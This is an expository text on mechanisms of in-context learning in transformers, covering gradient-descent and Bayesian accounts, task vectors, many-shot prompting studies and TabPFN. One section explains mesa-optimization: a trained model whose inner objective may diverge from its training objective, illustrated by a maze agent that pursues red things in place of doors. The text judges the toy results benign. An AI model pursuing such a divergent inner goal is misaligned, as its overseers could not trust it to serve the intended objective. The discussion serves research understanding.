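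| Layer | Label left at $x = 1$ | Label left at $x = 2$ | Added to the prediction | Prediction so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 5.25 |

Each layer halves the remaining error here, and the predictions approach 6. On this reading, depth sets the number of steps, so a network with 96 layers, like GPT-3, could take at most 96 steps in one forward pass. More examples in the context would give each step more information but would not add steps.

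Ordinary attention on the same numbers instead takes a weighted average of the labels, as an induction head does. With scores of 3 and 6, the exponentials give the second point about 95% of the attention, so the average of the labels 2 and 4 is about 3.9. It can't reach 6, because an average can't exceed the larger label.

To test whether training finds the constructed solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten unknowns and compared it with one step of gradient descent. The two had the same loss, and their predictions changed with the query in nearly the same way. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones did not raise the loss. The two methods also deteriorated together when the test inputs were larger than the training inputs, which would be unlikely if the layer were doing something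 else.

Each of these tokens contained both an input and its label, unlike tokens in text. In a further experiment, inputs and labels were separate tokens. A two-layer network then matched one step of gradient descent, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Its first layer became sensitive to neighbouring tokens just before performance jumped. Von Oswald and colleagues concluded that this layer joins each input to its label and the second layer performs the gradient descent step. The joining resembles what the previous-token head does in the induction circuit, so the two mechanisms may share their first stage.

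### Better steps than plain gradient descent

Deeper trained networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. This is to be expected, because training tunes the inner algorithm to a particular range of problems. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes this as the unusual feature of in-context learners, noting that least squares also turns examples into predictions, but the in-context method is itself learned by optimising over many prompts.

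One improvement concerns inputs that vary much more in one direction than in another. Suppose the average square of the first feature is 1 and that of the second is 0.01. With $\eta = 1$, one step removes the whole error in the first direction but only 1% of it in the second. Larger steps soon overshoot in the first direction, so plain gradient descent is slow. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix $P$ that evens this out:

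$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} - \eta P\,\nabla L(\mathbf{w})$$

If $P$ is the inverse of the average of $\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^\top$, a single step with $\eta = 1$ reaches the least-squares solution. The step uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, which makes this a second-order method.

Von Oswald and colleagues' networks approximated this by changing the inputs between steps. Each layer replaced $\mathbf{x}_j$ with $(I - \gamma XX^\top)\mathbf{x}_j$, where $X$ collects the inputs and $\gamma$ is a number fixed in training. This shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. If the entries of $XX^\top$ for the two features were 1 and 0.01 and $\gamma$ were 0.5, one such change would reduce their ratio from 100 to about 25. Plain gradient descent with this addition matched a five-layer network almost perfectly after the researchers fitted ten extra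 numbers.

Mathematical results support parts of this picture. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves the claim in its title for one layer of linear attention. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that the best linear transformer takes a preconditioned step, with a $P$ that depends on the statistics of the training problems. The best $P$ can also depend on the number of examples in the context. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) studied a network of two layers with the same weights on two-dimensional problems, and found that the best $P$ only rescales the gradient with fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates it with 15 or more.

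The results so far concern linear relationships. In a full transformer, the feed-forward blocks can first convert each input into more useful features, and attention can then fit a linear rule to those features. Von Oswald and colleagues got this to work on sine waves. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) built similar problems with a fixed conversion step and found signs of the same two steps in trained transformers.

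The account can also include the exponentials in standard attention. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) studied a classification task in which each label belonged to a region on a sphere. They showed that standard attention can carry out a step of kernel gradient descent, which replaces the product $\mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}_q$ with a similarity function that falls off with distance. Because attention divides by the total similarity, the step is smaller when many examples lie close to the query. Trained layers behaved much as predicted, and standard attention beat linear attention on the harder versions of the task.

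But a similarity-weighted vote of nearby examples also describes that formula very well. A single step of gradient descent from zero can be the same calculation as a comparison with similar cases. The gradient-descent reading makes more distinctive predictions when there are several layers, because each layer should then work on what the previous one left unexplained.

### Mesa-optimization

The AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a trained model that does its own optimising a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and calls the training algorithm that produced it the base optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in,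 but it isn't an optimizer, because nothing inside it searches.

The concern was that the inner objective may differ from the one used in training. For example, an agent trained in mazes where every door was red might have learnt to reach either doors or red things, and its behaviour would look the same in both cases until it entered a maze with blue doors.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, used the term for something much more modest. Their earlier networks had trained on regression problems, so the training more or less demanded a regression method. This time the networks just predicted the next element of a sequence, as language models do. Each sequence followed its own hidden rule, $\mathbf{s}_{t+1} = W\mathbf{s}_t + \text{noise}$, with a new random matrix $W$ every time.

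A single linear attention layer again learnt almost exactly one gradient step. In deeper networks, probes could read the next element more accurately from later layers and with more context. They could also increasingly recover the preconditioned inputs, as they should if the network was making the problem easier to solve while solving it. Standard transformers with three and seven layers improved with context almost exactly as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm would. The exponentials mattered little after the first layer. When the sequences had enough dimensions, replacing the attention in any one later layer with linear attention barely reduced performance.

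They also designed an attention layer that solves the least-squares problem in one step. A network with one ordinary layer and one of these outperformed a standard seven-layer transformer. That fits the claim that the standard network was approximating least squares, but a good least-squares layer would help on such data even if the standard network were doing something else.

The models could then do regression tasks that were not part of their training, but they had learnt that every element predicts the next one. In a series $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$, they therefore also treated the unrelated $y_1$ and $x_2$ as a pair. With $n$ examples this adds $n - 1$ false pairs, and the error rose before it fell. A trained separator token between the examples helped. One can see this as a harmless, small-scale version of Hubinger's red doors, since the inner objective suited the training sequences but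 not the new task.

The models could also learn two regression tasks in a row. This is closer to learning over time, but it isn't clear that the first task made the second easier. The first task would slow down a solver that weighs all past pairs equally. For example, after (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit $w = 2$, the pairs (1, −2) and (2, −4), which fit $w = −2$, would only bring its estimate of $w$ to 0.

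This doesn't make the network an agent with goals. Its inner objective is the prediction error on the sequence in its context, and lowering that error changes only the next prediction. It's debatable whether the network meets the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, because a layer that computes one gradient step doesn't compare candidate solutions and doesn't need to represent the loss. Hubinger and colleagues warned that the term does not mean a subagent inside the network, and von Oswald and colleagues call their result a toy model.

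Even in toy models, training does not always produce gradient descent. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) analysed the training of a one-layer linear transformer on sequences of this type and found a condition under which the model learns to carry out gradient descent. Without that condition, the trained network did not in general carry out plain gradient descent.

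### The Bayesian account

Another explanation describes the prediction that a good learner should make and leaves open how the layers compute it. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how its text continues. A good text predictor must work out the concept from what it has read so far. Given a prompt, it should weigh the possible concepts $z$ by how probable the prompt makes them:

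$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_z p(y \mid z, \text{prompt})\; p(z \mid \text{prompt})$$

In the "pelk" example, the four demonstrations don't change the odds that pretraining set between floating and plant matter. Adding "ice: pelk" would shift nearly all the probability to floating.

Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of inference can find the right concept if the concepts are distinguishable enough, even though a list of demonstrations looks unlike an ordinary document. They also trained small transformers and LSTMs on artificial text with hidden concepts, and both learnt in context.

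The Bayesian account doesn't necessarily conflict with gradient descent. Raventós and colleagues used two Bayesian predictors as benchmarks, and a network may reach one of them, ridge regression, through gradient steps. A Bayesian account requires a language model's predictions to be consistent with one another in the right way, which researchers can test without knowing the mechanism.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) did so in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian? A Martingale Perspective*. Imagine a coin that has landed heads six times in ten. A Bayesian who began with no preference puts the chance of another head at 7/12. Now let this person imagine the next toss, with those odds, and update on it as though it were real. The estimate rises to 8/13 after an imagined head and falls to 7/13 after a tail. On average it stays the same:

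$$\tfrac{7}{12}\cdot\tfrac{8}{13} + \tfrac{5}{12}\cdot\tfrac{7}{13} = \tfrac{7}{12}$$

This is the martingale property, which holds whenever a Bayesian treats the order of the data as irrelevant. Without it, a model's predictions could shift systematically when its own guesses are fed back to it. Falck and colleagues had language models continue sequences of data and checked whether the predictions drifted. They found violations of the property, and also found that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

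The conclusion holds for learners that treat the examples as interchangeable. But order matters in nearly everything people write, so a model of ordinary text has good reason not to treat them that way. A run of coin tosses in a document may end, turn into a pattern or illustrate a point about bias. A predictor could weigh these possibilities in a perfectly Bayesian way and still fail the test. The results therefore count more against using a language model for statistical inference that ignores order than against the looser idea that it infers what kind of text it has been given.

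### Do large language models do any of this?

The regression networks are tiny and were trained only on numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their 2022 findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) make the main argument for extending those findings to language in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*. They pointed out that the formula for linear attention can be rewritten as a weight matrix plus an update from the demonstrations, much as in the derivation above. They then compared putting examples in a GPT model's prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same examples. On six classification tasks, the two methods changed the models' predictions, internal representations and attention in similar ways.

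Two methods that both teach a model to label film reviews will produce overlapping outputs, even if they work differently. *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) raised more specific objections. The regression experiments trained networks explicitly to learn from examples, whereas language models pick up this ability from text. The hand-built weights in the theory also look unlike those of real language models. And the order of demonstrations affected in-context learning and gradient descent differently.

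The last objection doesn't rule out gradient descent. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples in every step, gives the same result in any order. But each token in a language model sees only what came before it, so even a method built from gradient steps could depend on order. Shen and colleagues' direct comparison is a stronger objection. On LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on natural text, prompting and gradient descent diverged in performance and changed the distribution over output tokens differently. How closely the two methods agreed varied with the dataset and the number of demonstrations. Shen and colleagues regard the equivalence as an open hypothesis, which still seems the fairest description for language models.

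Other researchers started from language models and looked for how the demonstrations change their activations. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models lists such as countries with their capitals, each pair joined by an arrow. They copied the activations at the last arrow, in a middle layer, into a forward pass with a new country and no demonstrations. The model often named the right capital. Across a range of such tasks, the models kept roughly 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the demonstrations in the prompt.

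So a single list of numbers, or vector, can carry most of what the demonstrations contributed, at least for simple tasks. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to a small number of attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and added the averages together. When they added the resulting vector to the model's activations, the model carried out the task on new words, even in ordinary prose that looked nothing like the original prompts.

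The task recognition head that Gibson and colleagues found in small networks also produced such a vector, which selected one of the memorised chains. Finding a vector in a language model doesn't show whether it likewise points to a task the model already knows, as naming capitals surely is, or encodes the result of a calculation, like the least-squares solution that Akyürek's probes recovered.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that produce function vectors with induction heads in 12 language models. Disabling the function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than disabling the induction heads, especially in the larger models. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads and changed during training, so Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model acquire the function-vector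 mechanism.

Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small models and measured how much the loss fell over the course of a text, not few-shot accuracy. The two findings can both be right, but induction heads alone no longer seem enough to explain few-shot learning in larger models.

### Context as a change to the weights

There is also an exact sense in which any context acts like a change to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) derive it in *Learning without training*. Look at one layer and one token. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the output of attention for that token when the context is missing and $\mathbf{a}'$ its output when the context is there. The feed-forward block that follows begins by multiplying this output by a weight matrix $W$. Then

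$$W\mathbf{a}' = W\mathbf{a} + W(\mathbf{a}' - \mathbf{a}) = (W + \Delta W)\,\mathbf{a}, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W(\mathbf{a}' - \mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{a}^\top}{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}}$$

The last step works because $\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{a}$ cancels the denominator. The block therefore gives the same result with the context and the old weights as without the context and with the new weights. If the layer also adds its input back to its output, as most do, the equality also requires a correction to the bias. $\Delta W$ is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have.

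Take these values:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \quad \mathbf{a} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad \mathbf{a}' = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Both $W\mathbf{a}'$ and $(W + \Delta W)\mathbf{a}$ come to $(5, 2)$.

The identity is correct, and it explains how a frozen layer can behave as if it had been retrained. But it requires only that $\mathbf{a}$ isn't zero, so it holds whether the context is a thousand worked examples, a shopping list or random characters, and even if the network has never been trained. It therefore can't be evidence that the model has learnt anything.

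The change is also much narrower than one from fine-tuning. It depends on $\mathbf{a}$, so every token and layer has its own $\Delta W$. In the example, the $\Delta W$ above would have no effect on a token with attention output $(0, 1)$, because their product is zero. A fine-tuned matrix applies to every later input, as would a matrix changed by the real gradient steps that some systems take while in use.

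Dherin and colleagues go further and write the changes from successive context tokens as steps of gradient descent. But the loss differs for each token, and any change to a matrix can be written as a gradient step on some loss. The regression results are stronger because the loss is fixed in advance as the squared error on the examples, and trained networks reduce it.

### When the examples resemble one another

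Nearly all of the regression work assumes that the examples are independent, but experiences over time are correlated. An employee's cases on Tuesday resemble Monday's, and consecutive lines in a log often relate to the same fault. In *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked out how such correlations affect in-context regression.

They let the correlation between the inputs at positions $a$ and $b$ be $K_{ab}$, with $K_{aa} = 1$. If the new case is unrelated to the context, then $\ell$ correlated examples are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

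$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell, \qquad k_2 = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the variance of the label noise. With independent inputs, $k_2$ is 1 and there is no reduction in the effective number of examples. If the correlation is about 0.82 between neighbours and fades to 0.14 between examples ten places apart ($K_{ab} = e^{-|a-b|/5}$), $k_2$ is about 5.1. With $\rho = 0.1$, a thousand such examples are worth about 213 independent ones. The reduction is smaller when the labels are noisier, because even a near-repeat of an earlier example helps average out the noise.

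In the second result, by contrast, the error falls when the new case is also correlated with the context, as tomorrow's work usually is with today's. The gain was modest for linear attention but much larger for standard attention, which can concentrate its weight on the examples most relevant to the query. So the gradient-descent theory, which uses linear attention to stay tractable, leaves out an advantage that matters when a model learns from a continuous stream.

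Letey and colleagues derived the formula for a simplified linear-attention model and checked its predictions on more realistic transformers, but only on regression tasks. The figure of 213 therefore can't be used to estimate how much a language model learns from a thousand similar emails. The theory also assumes that correlations fade over a distance much shorter than the context. If they persist across a fixed fraction of the context, the effective number of examples stops growing with length, and a window ten times as long may hold hardly any more independent evidence.

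## What happens when the window holds thousands of examples?

GPT-3's window typically had room for only 10 to 100 demonstrations. A window of hundreds of thousands of tokens can hold the entire training set for many tasks. Researchers call a prompt "many-shot" when it contains hundreds or thousands of demonstrations.

Agarwal, Singh and colleagues began the systematic study of such prompts in 2024 with *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, which tested Google's Gemini 1.5. The model did much better on classification, translation and other tasks than it had with only a few examples, and on some of them it came close to specialised systems. However, the longest prompt did not always give the best results.

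Writing hundreds of worked solutions by hand takes a lot of work, so Agarwal and colleagues also tried two kinds of prompt that require less of it. "Reinforced ICL" uses worked solutions written by a model, and "unsupervised ICL" uses questions without answers. If questions alone improve performance, the prompt can only have shown the model what kind of problem to expect, since it contains no method for answering them.

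### Tasks with many labels

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested open models of about 7 billion parameters on five classification datasets. For one dataset, Banking-77, the model must assign one of 77 labels, such as "top up failed", to a bank customer's message. They averaged each result over 10 random draws of demonstrations and let the models output only valid labels.

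The models included the original Llama 2, with a window of 4,096 tokens, and a version that other researchers had adapted to 80,000 tokens. The original could hold 100 to 162 demonstrations, and the adapted version could hold up to 2,000. With the longer window, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points. The table gives the best accuracy in percent.

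| Dataset | Labels | Random examples, short window | Random examples, long window | Similar examples, short window | Random examples needed for 95% of the best score, long window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 75 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 500 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 500 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 93.2 | 750 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 1,000 |

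Adding examples kept helping for longer on datasets with more labels. To check whether the number of labels was the cause, Bertsch and colleagues randomly removed half the labels. On Clinic-150, the model then reached 95% of its best score with about 23% of the window filled, down from 50%. On TREC-fine, though, it needed slightly more of the window than before, so the number of labels isn't the only factor.

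For the column for similar examples, a search program called BM25 picked out the training examples that shared the most words with each test message. With a single demonstration, this beat random choice on Banking-77 by 51.5 points, but with 1,500 demonstrations its lead was only 4.9 points. A long random prompt also saves computation, because the software can compute its KV cache once and reuse it for every message, whereas it has to process a new retrieved prompt each time.

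On four of the five datasets, about a hundred well-chosen examples in the short window outperformed as many as 2,000 random ones in the long window. The comparison slightly favours retrieval, which could search the full training set of 5,000 to 19,000 examples. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit of a long prompt comes from a few examples that happen to resemble the query.

Bertsch and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on the same data. With few examples, prompting generally did better than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small additional matrices. Full fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on most datasets, but only with far more examples than would fit in the window. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples. But a fine-tuned model needs much less compute to run afterwards, since it doesn't have to attend to a thousand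 demonstrations for every query.

### What a rising curve can show

It's natural to read such a curve as a record of learning, in which the model understands the task a little better with each example. But simple lookup also produces a rising curve. Suppose a model can only copy the label of a matching demonstration, and the task has $L$ equally common labels. After $n$ random demonstrations, the chance that the right label has appeared at least once is

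$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{L}\right)^n.$$

If demonstrations are drawn at random and all labels are equally common, the chance that a given label has appeared at least once is 84% after 10 demonstrations with six labels. With 151 labels, it is 6% after 10 demonstrations, 49% after 100 and 96% after 500. If the model copies the label of a similar demonstration, accuracy would therefore rise smoothly and level off later on tasks with more labels, much as it did in Bertsch and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy could keep rising even after every label had appeared, because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match.

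A few dozen demonstrations should be enough to identify the task, but accuracy on Clinic-150 keeps climbing for hundreds more, so identifying the task can't be their only effect. The later examples must also supply some information about particular messages and labels. The accuracy curve can't show whether the model only looks up that information or infers a general rule from it.

Bertsch and colleagues restricted attention to test whether the model fits a rule to the whole set of demonstrations. They divided the demonstrations into blocks and let each block attend only to nearby blocks and the first block, while the query could still attend to everything. If the model were fitting such a rule, cutting the links between distant demonstrations should hurt performance badly. But on Banking-77, blocks of 50 demonstrations were enough to recover 95% of normal performance. Blocks of fewer than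 10 recovered almost none of it, so a demonstration does need some neighbours to be useful.

In a second experiment, Bertsch and colleagues kept the block size fixed and added more blocks. As long as each block held at least about 10 examples, accuracy rose sharply with the number of blocks, even though no example had more context than before. They concluded that long prompts help mainly because the query can attend to more relevant examples.

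The results of Bertsch and colleagues also fit a single step of gradient descent much better than multiple steps, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model sorting short messages. In the multi-step construction of von Oswald and colleagues, each layer adjusts every example using all the others, so most of the links that Bertsch and colleagues removed would be essential. A single step needs only the query to attend to all the examples, and amounts to a vote weighted by similarity.

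### The order of the examples

Few-shot prompts are known to be sensitive to the order of their examples. The effect is weaker in many-shot classification. Bertsch and colleagues found that reshuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as reshuffling 10.

Random shuffling is a mild test, however, because it leaves the labels mixed. Grouping the examples by label lowered accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points at 1,169 demonstrations. This fits the result with blocks, since a demonstration whose neighbours all share its label has nothing nearby to contrast with. Similar cases also tend to come together in real work, so a log of that work would be closer to the sorted prompt than to the shuffled one.

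### Fitting a formula to the curve

If performance changed predictably with the number of demonstrations, $n$, a few short prompts would be enough to judge whether a very long one is worth using. Researchers usually fit a power law, $a n^{-\alpha} + b$, where $b$ is the level that performance approaches and $a$ and $\alpha$ are fitted numbers. Each doubling of $n$ shrinks the gap to $b$ by the same factor. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, halving the gap takes four times as many demonstrations.

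Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived an alternative from the idea that a model infers which task it has been given. In the simplest version there are two possibilities, the right task with prior probability $\rho_+$ and everything else with $\rho_-$. A demonstration has probability $P_+$ under the first and $P_-$ under the second. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds of the right task by $P_+/P_-$, and the probability of the next correct example after $n$ of them is

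$$p_n = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\,n+1} + \rho_- P_-^{\,n+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\,n} + \rho_- P_-^{\,n}}.$$

If $\rho_+ = 0.1$, $P_+ = 0.9$ and $P_- = 0.3$, the odds of the right task start at 1 to 9 and triple with each example. The probability goes from 0.36 to 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.84, and then levels off just below 0.9. $P_+$ and $P_-$ never change, so this learning curve comes only from the learner becoming surer about which of two familiar tasks it faces.

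The full law also replaces $n$ in the exponents with $Kn$, where $K$ measures how informative one example is. The derivation treats all examples as identical, so it does not account for a model finding one that is especially similar to the query.

Arora and colleagues compared this Bayesian law with a power law and two other formulas on small transformers trained on artificial text. When fitted to the whole curve, all four had errors of 2.7 to 2.8% of the average probability. They then fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law had an error of 4.9%, the power law 6.2%, and the other two 8.1% and 11.4%. On seven published Llama and Gemma models, most of the differences between the formulas were not statistically significant.

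Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners, since formulas not based on Bayesian theory fit equally well. Their law may be useful for forecasting from a short prompt, but its good fit is weak evidence about the mechanism.

### Where the curves flatten or fall

How many examples it takes before adding more stops helping depends a lot on the task. When a task has only two or three labels, a handful may be enough. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on whether one sentence follows from another. A few representative examples worked as well as larger sets, or better, though this varied by model and dataset.

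In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range, testing two Gemini 1.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets in translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. They kept doubling the number of demonstrations until they filled the window or ran out of data. Performance generally rose, then levelled off, and began to decline as the prompt approached the limit of the window. The decline was clearest in summarisation, where each example is long.

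They also compared random selection with four more careful ways of choosing examples. Of 216 comparisons, only 18 showed a significant advantage for the more careful method, and chance alone could account for about 11 of those. They explain this by how well random examples cover the dataset. When they represented each example as a point in space, 64 random examples in most cases spanned more than 80% of the volume that the full dataset occupied. But this measures how far out the points reach, not how densely they fill the space, so a set can score well and still contain nothing close to a particular query. That may be why Bertsch and colleagues found that retrieval kept a small lead on tasks with many labels.

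Too many examples can reduce accuracy. In *AdapShot*, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B up to 1,024 demonstrations on QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Accuracy rose from 20.3% with no demonstrations to 54.1% with 8 and 78.0% with 256, but fell to 66.7% with 1,024. With only two possible answers, 20.3% is far worse than guessing, so the model must often have failed to give its answer in the expected form. Some of the early gain presumably came from learning that form.

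Bertsch and colleagues found something similar with two much stronger models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the models on Clinic-150 with 50 to 3,000 demonstrations and let them output any text. Accuracy levelled off fairly early, and at least part of the improvement came from fewer invalid labels.

*Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) used the longest prompts, increasing the demonstrations from 128 tokens to about a million. It tested translation in Javanese and Sundanese on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, both with million-token windows. Most of the gain came by 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, or 2 to 6% of the window. It was about 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale of overlap with a reference translation. Quality dropped in the second half of the window, sometimes below the level reached with no examples, and one of the models, Qwen,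 produced abnormally long outputs.

The kind of text also mattered. Sentences paired with their translations worked best, and plain text in the target language worked worst. But instructions with answers, written entirely in Javanese or Sundanese, worked almost as well as the sentence pairs, even though they included no translations. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing the language in use. Salim and colleagues also took their demonstrations and test sentences from different sources. This makes large gains harder to get than in most many-shot studies, but it is closer to how people would use the method.

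The classification results don't look so different when measured in tokens. Examples from Clinic-150 average 22 tokens, so the thousand examples that Llama 2 needed take up only about 22,000 tokens. These models are all fairly small or old, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

Ou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues that may help to explain the variation. It distinguished between tasks that a model can solve using a few similar examples and tasks that require it to use all the examples. Models could handle 64,000 tokens on the first kind of task, but some were already getting worse at 16,000 on the second.

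### Demonstrations with worked solutions

In a classification task, the most similar example often has the right label, but two mathematics problems can look alike and need different methods. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this case with demonstrations that each contained a question, a worked solution and an answer. A geometry demonstration was about 30 times as long as one from Banking-77, so they stopped at 128 demonstrations.

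With more demonstrations, ordinary models improved steadily on classification, but their results on reasoning problems were erratic and often got worse. Even a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, mostly gained. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.18% with 16 demonstrations to 73.07% with 128. Individual results were less regular than this overall pattern.

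| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.18 | 65.76 | 65.14 | 73.07 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.67 | 87.96 | 86.30 | 90.93 |
| Qwen3-14B, questions about detective novels | 75.97 | 74.03 | 70.78 | 72.73 |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 75.99 | 74.74 | 75.37 | 75.78 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.63 | 91.11 | 88.56 | 91.48 |
| GPT-5.2, questions about detective novels | 80.52 | 82.47 | 83.77 | 85.71 |

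Only the last row rises at every step. Qwen's gain in geometry comes entirely between 64 and 128 demonstrations, and GPT-5.2 gains nothing there.

Chung and colleagues argue that reasoning models learn a procedure from the demonstrations rather than just matching patterns. One piece of evidence is that the demonstrations most similar to the query beat the least similar ones on Banking-77, but did worse than both the least similar ones and the original set on geometry, number theory and detective novels.

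In one case, the query was about a right triangle divided by a line from its right angle. The search returned a problem about triangles with angles of 30, 60 and 90 degrees, whose shortcut does not apply to the query. This is a good argument against lookup by wording, but a model that looked up demonstrations by method would show the same pattern. Chung and colleagues measured similarity from the questions alone, and they note that a less similar demonstration with the right structure did help.

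In their most direct test, they replaced every worked solution with the one from the first demonstration and left the questions and answers in place. If the model learns from the steps, this should remove the benefit of extra demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the replacement made little difference. With 128, Qwen3-14B scored 70.56% with the copied solutions and 73.07% with the original ones, and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 65.76% and 67.01%.

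The solutions therefore seem to contribute something, but without them the larger model still kept about half of the gain from 16 to 128 demonstrations, and the smaller model kept almost nine-tenths. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of 479 problems, which would make the differences only 12 and 6 problems. Differences that small are weak evidence that the models absorb procedures.

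Models did better with demonstrations they had written themselves than with those from the dataset, as one might expect from reinforced ICL. This held even when Chung and colleagues chose solutions with wrong answers. Given 16 geometry demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.6% when they were its own wrong solutions and 23.6% when they came from the dataset. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model follows reasoning more easily when it resembles its own. It may also be that an unfamiliar style disrupts a weak model, and its own style only avoids that disruption. In either case, the model can't be relying on the demonstrations for correct results.

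Their last argument is that order should matter to a learner, who benefits from a sensible sequence, but not to someone looking things up in a reference book. In several tests, accuracy varied more across five random orders as the number of worked solutions grew, the opposite of the trend in classification. But for Qwen3-14B on number theory, the standard deviation fell from 0.86 points with 16 demonstrations to 0.76 with 128.

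They then looked for sequences that change topic gradually. They treated each demonstration as a point in space and measured how sharply the path through the points turns. Smoother paths were associated with higher accuracy (the correlation between turning and accuracy was −0.55), and an ordering method based on this raised GPT-5.2's geometry score by 5.4 points at 64 demonstrations. In a controlled comparison, smooth orders always scored higher than jagged ones. But the advantage did not generally grow with the number of demonstrations. For GPT-5.2 in geometry, it was 7.7 points at 16 demonstrations and 0.6 at 128.

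So order does affect these models, which is evidence against the idea that they treat the prompt as an unordered store of examples. But it doesn't show that they build on earlier examples the way a student builds on earlier lessons. Attention in a transformer depends on position anyway, and an abrupt change of topic just before the query could cause errors even in a model that only retrieves relevant examples.

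### Transformers trained only to learn from tables

The regression networks of Garg and colleagues, unlike language models, were trained directly for in-context learning, but on toy problems. In 2022 Hollmann, Müller and colleagues applied the same approach to a practical task with TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data.

A hospital might have a table with a row for each patient, columns for age and test results, and a final column for the diagnosis. The usual method is to train a new model on each table. TabPFN instead takes the whole table as input, together with new rows with the diagnosis left blank, and fills in the blanks in one forward pass. Each completed row acts as a demonstration. TabPFN's weights come from training on millions of artificial tables. A program generates each table from its own set of randomly chosen cause-and-effect relationships.

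The first version of TabPFN handled up to about 1,000 rows, 100 numerical columns and 10 classes. The second, described by Hollmann and colleagues in *Nature* in 2025, was designed for up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They reported that on classification tasks it took 2.8 seconds to beat an ensemble of the strongest conventional methods tuned for four hours. Later in 2025, TabPFN-2.5 raised the intended limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. TabICL, a separate model from the same year, compresses each row into a single vector before comparing rows, and its developers ran it on tables of up to 500,000 rows.

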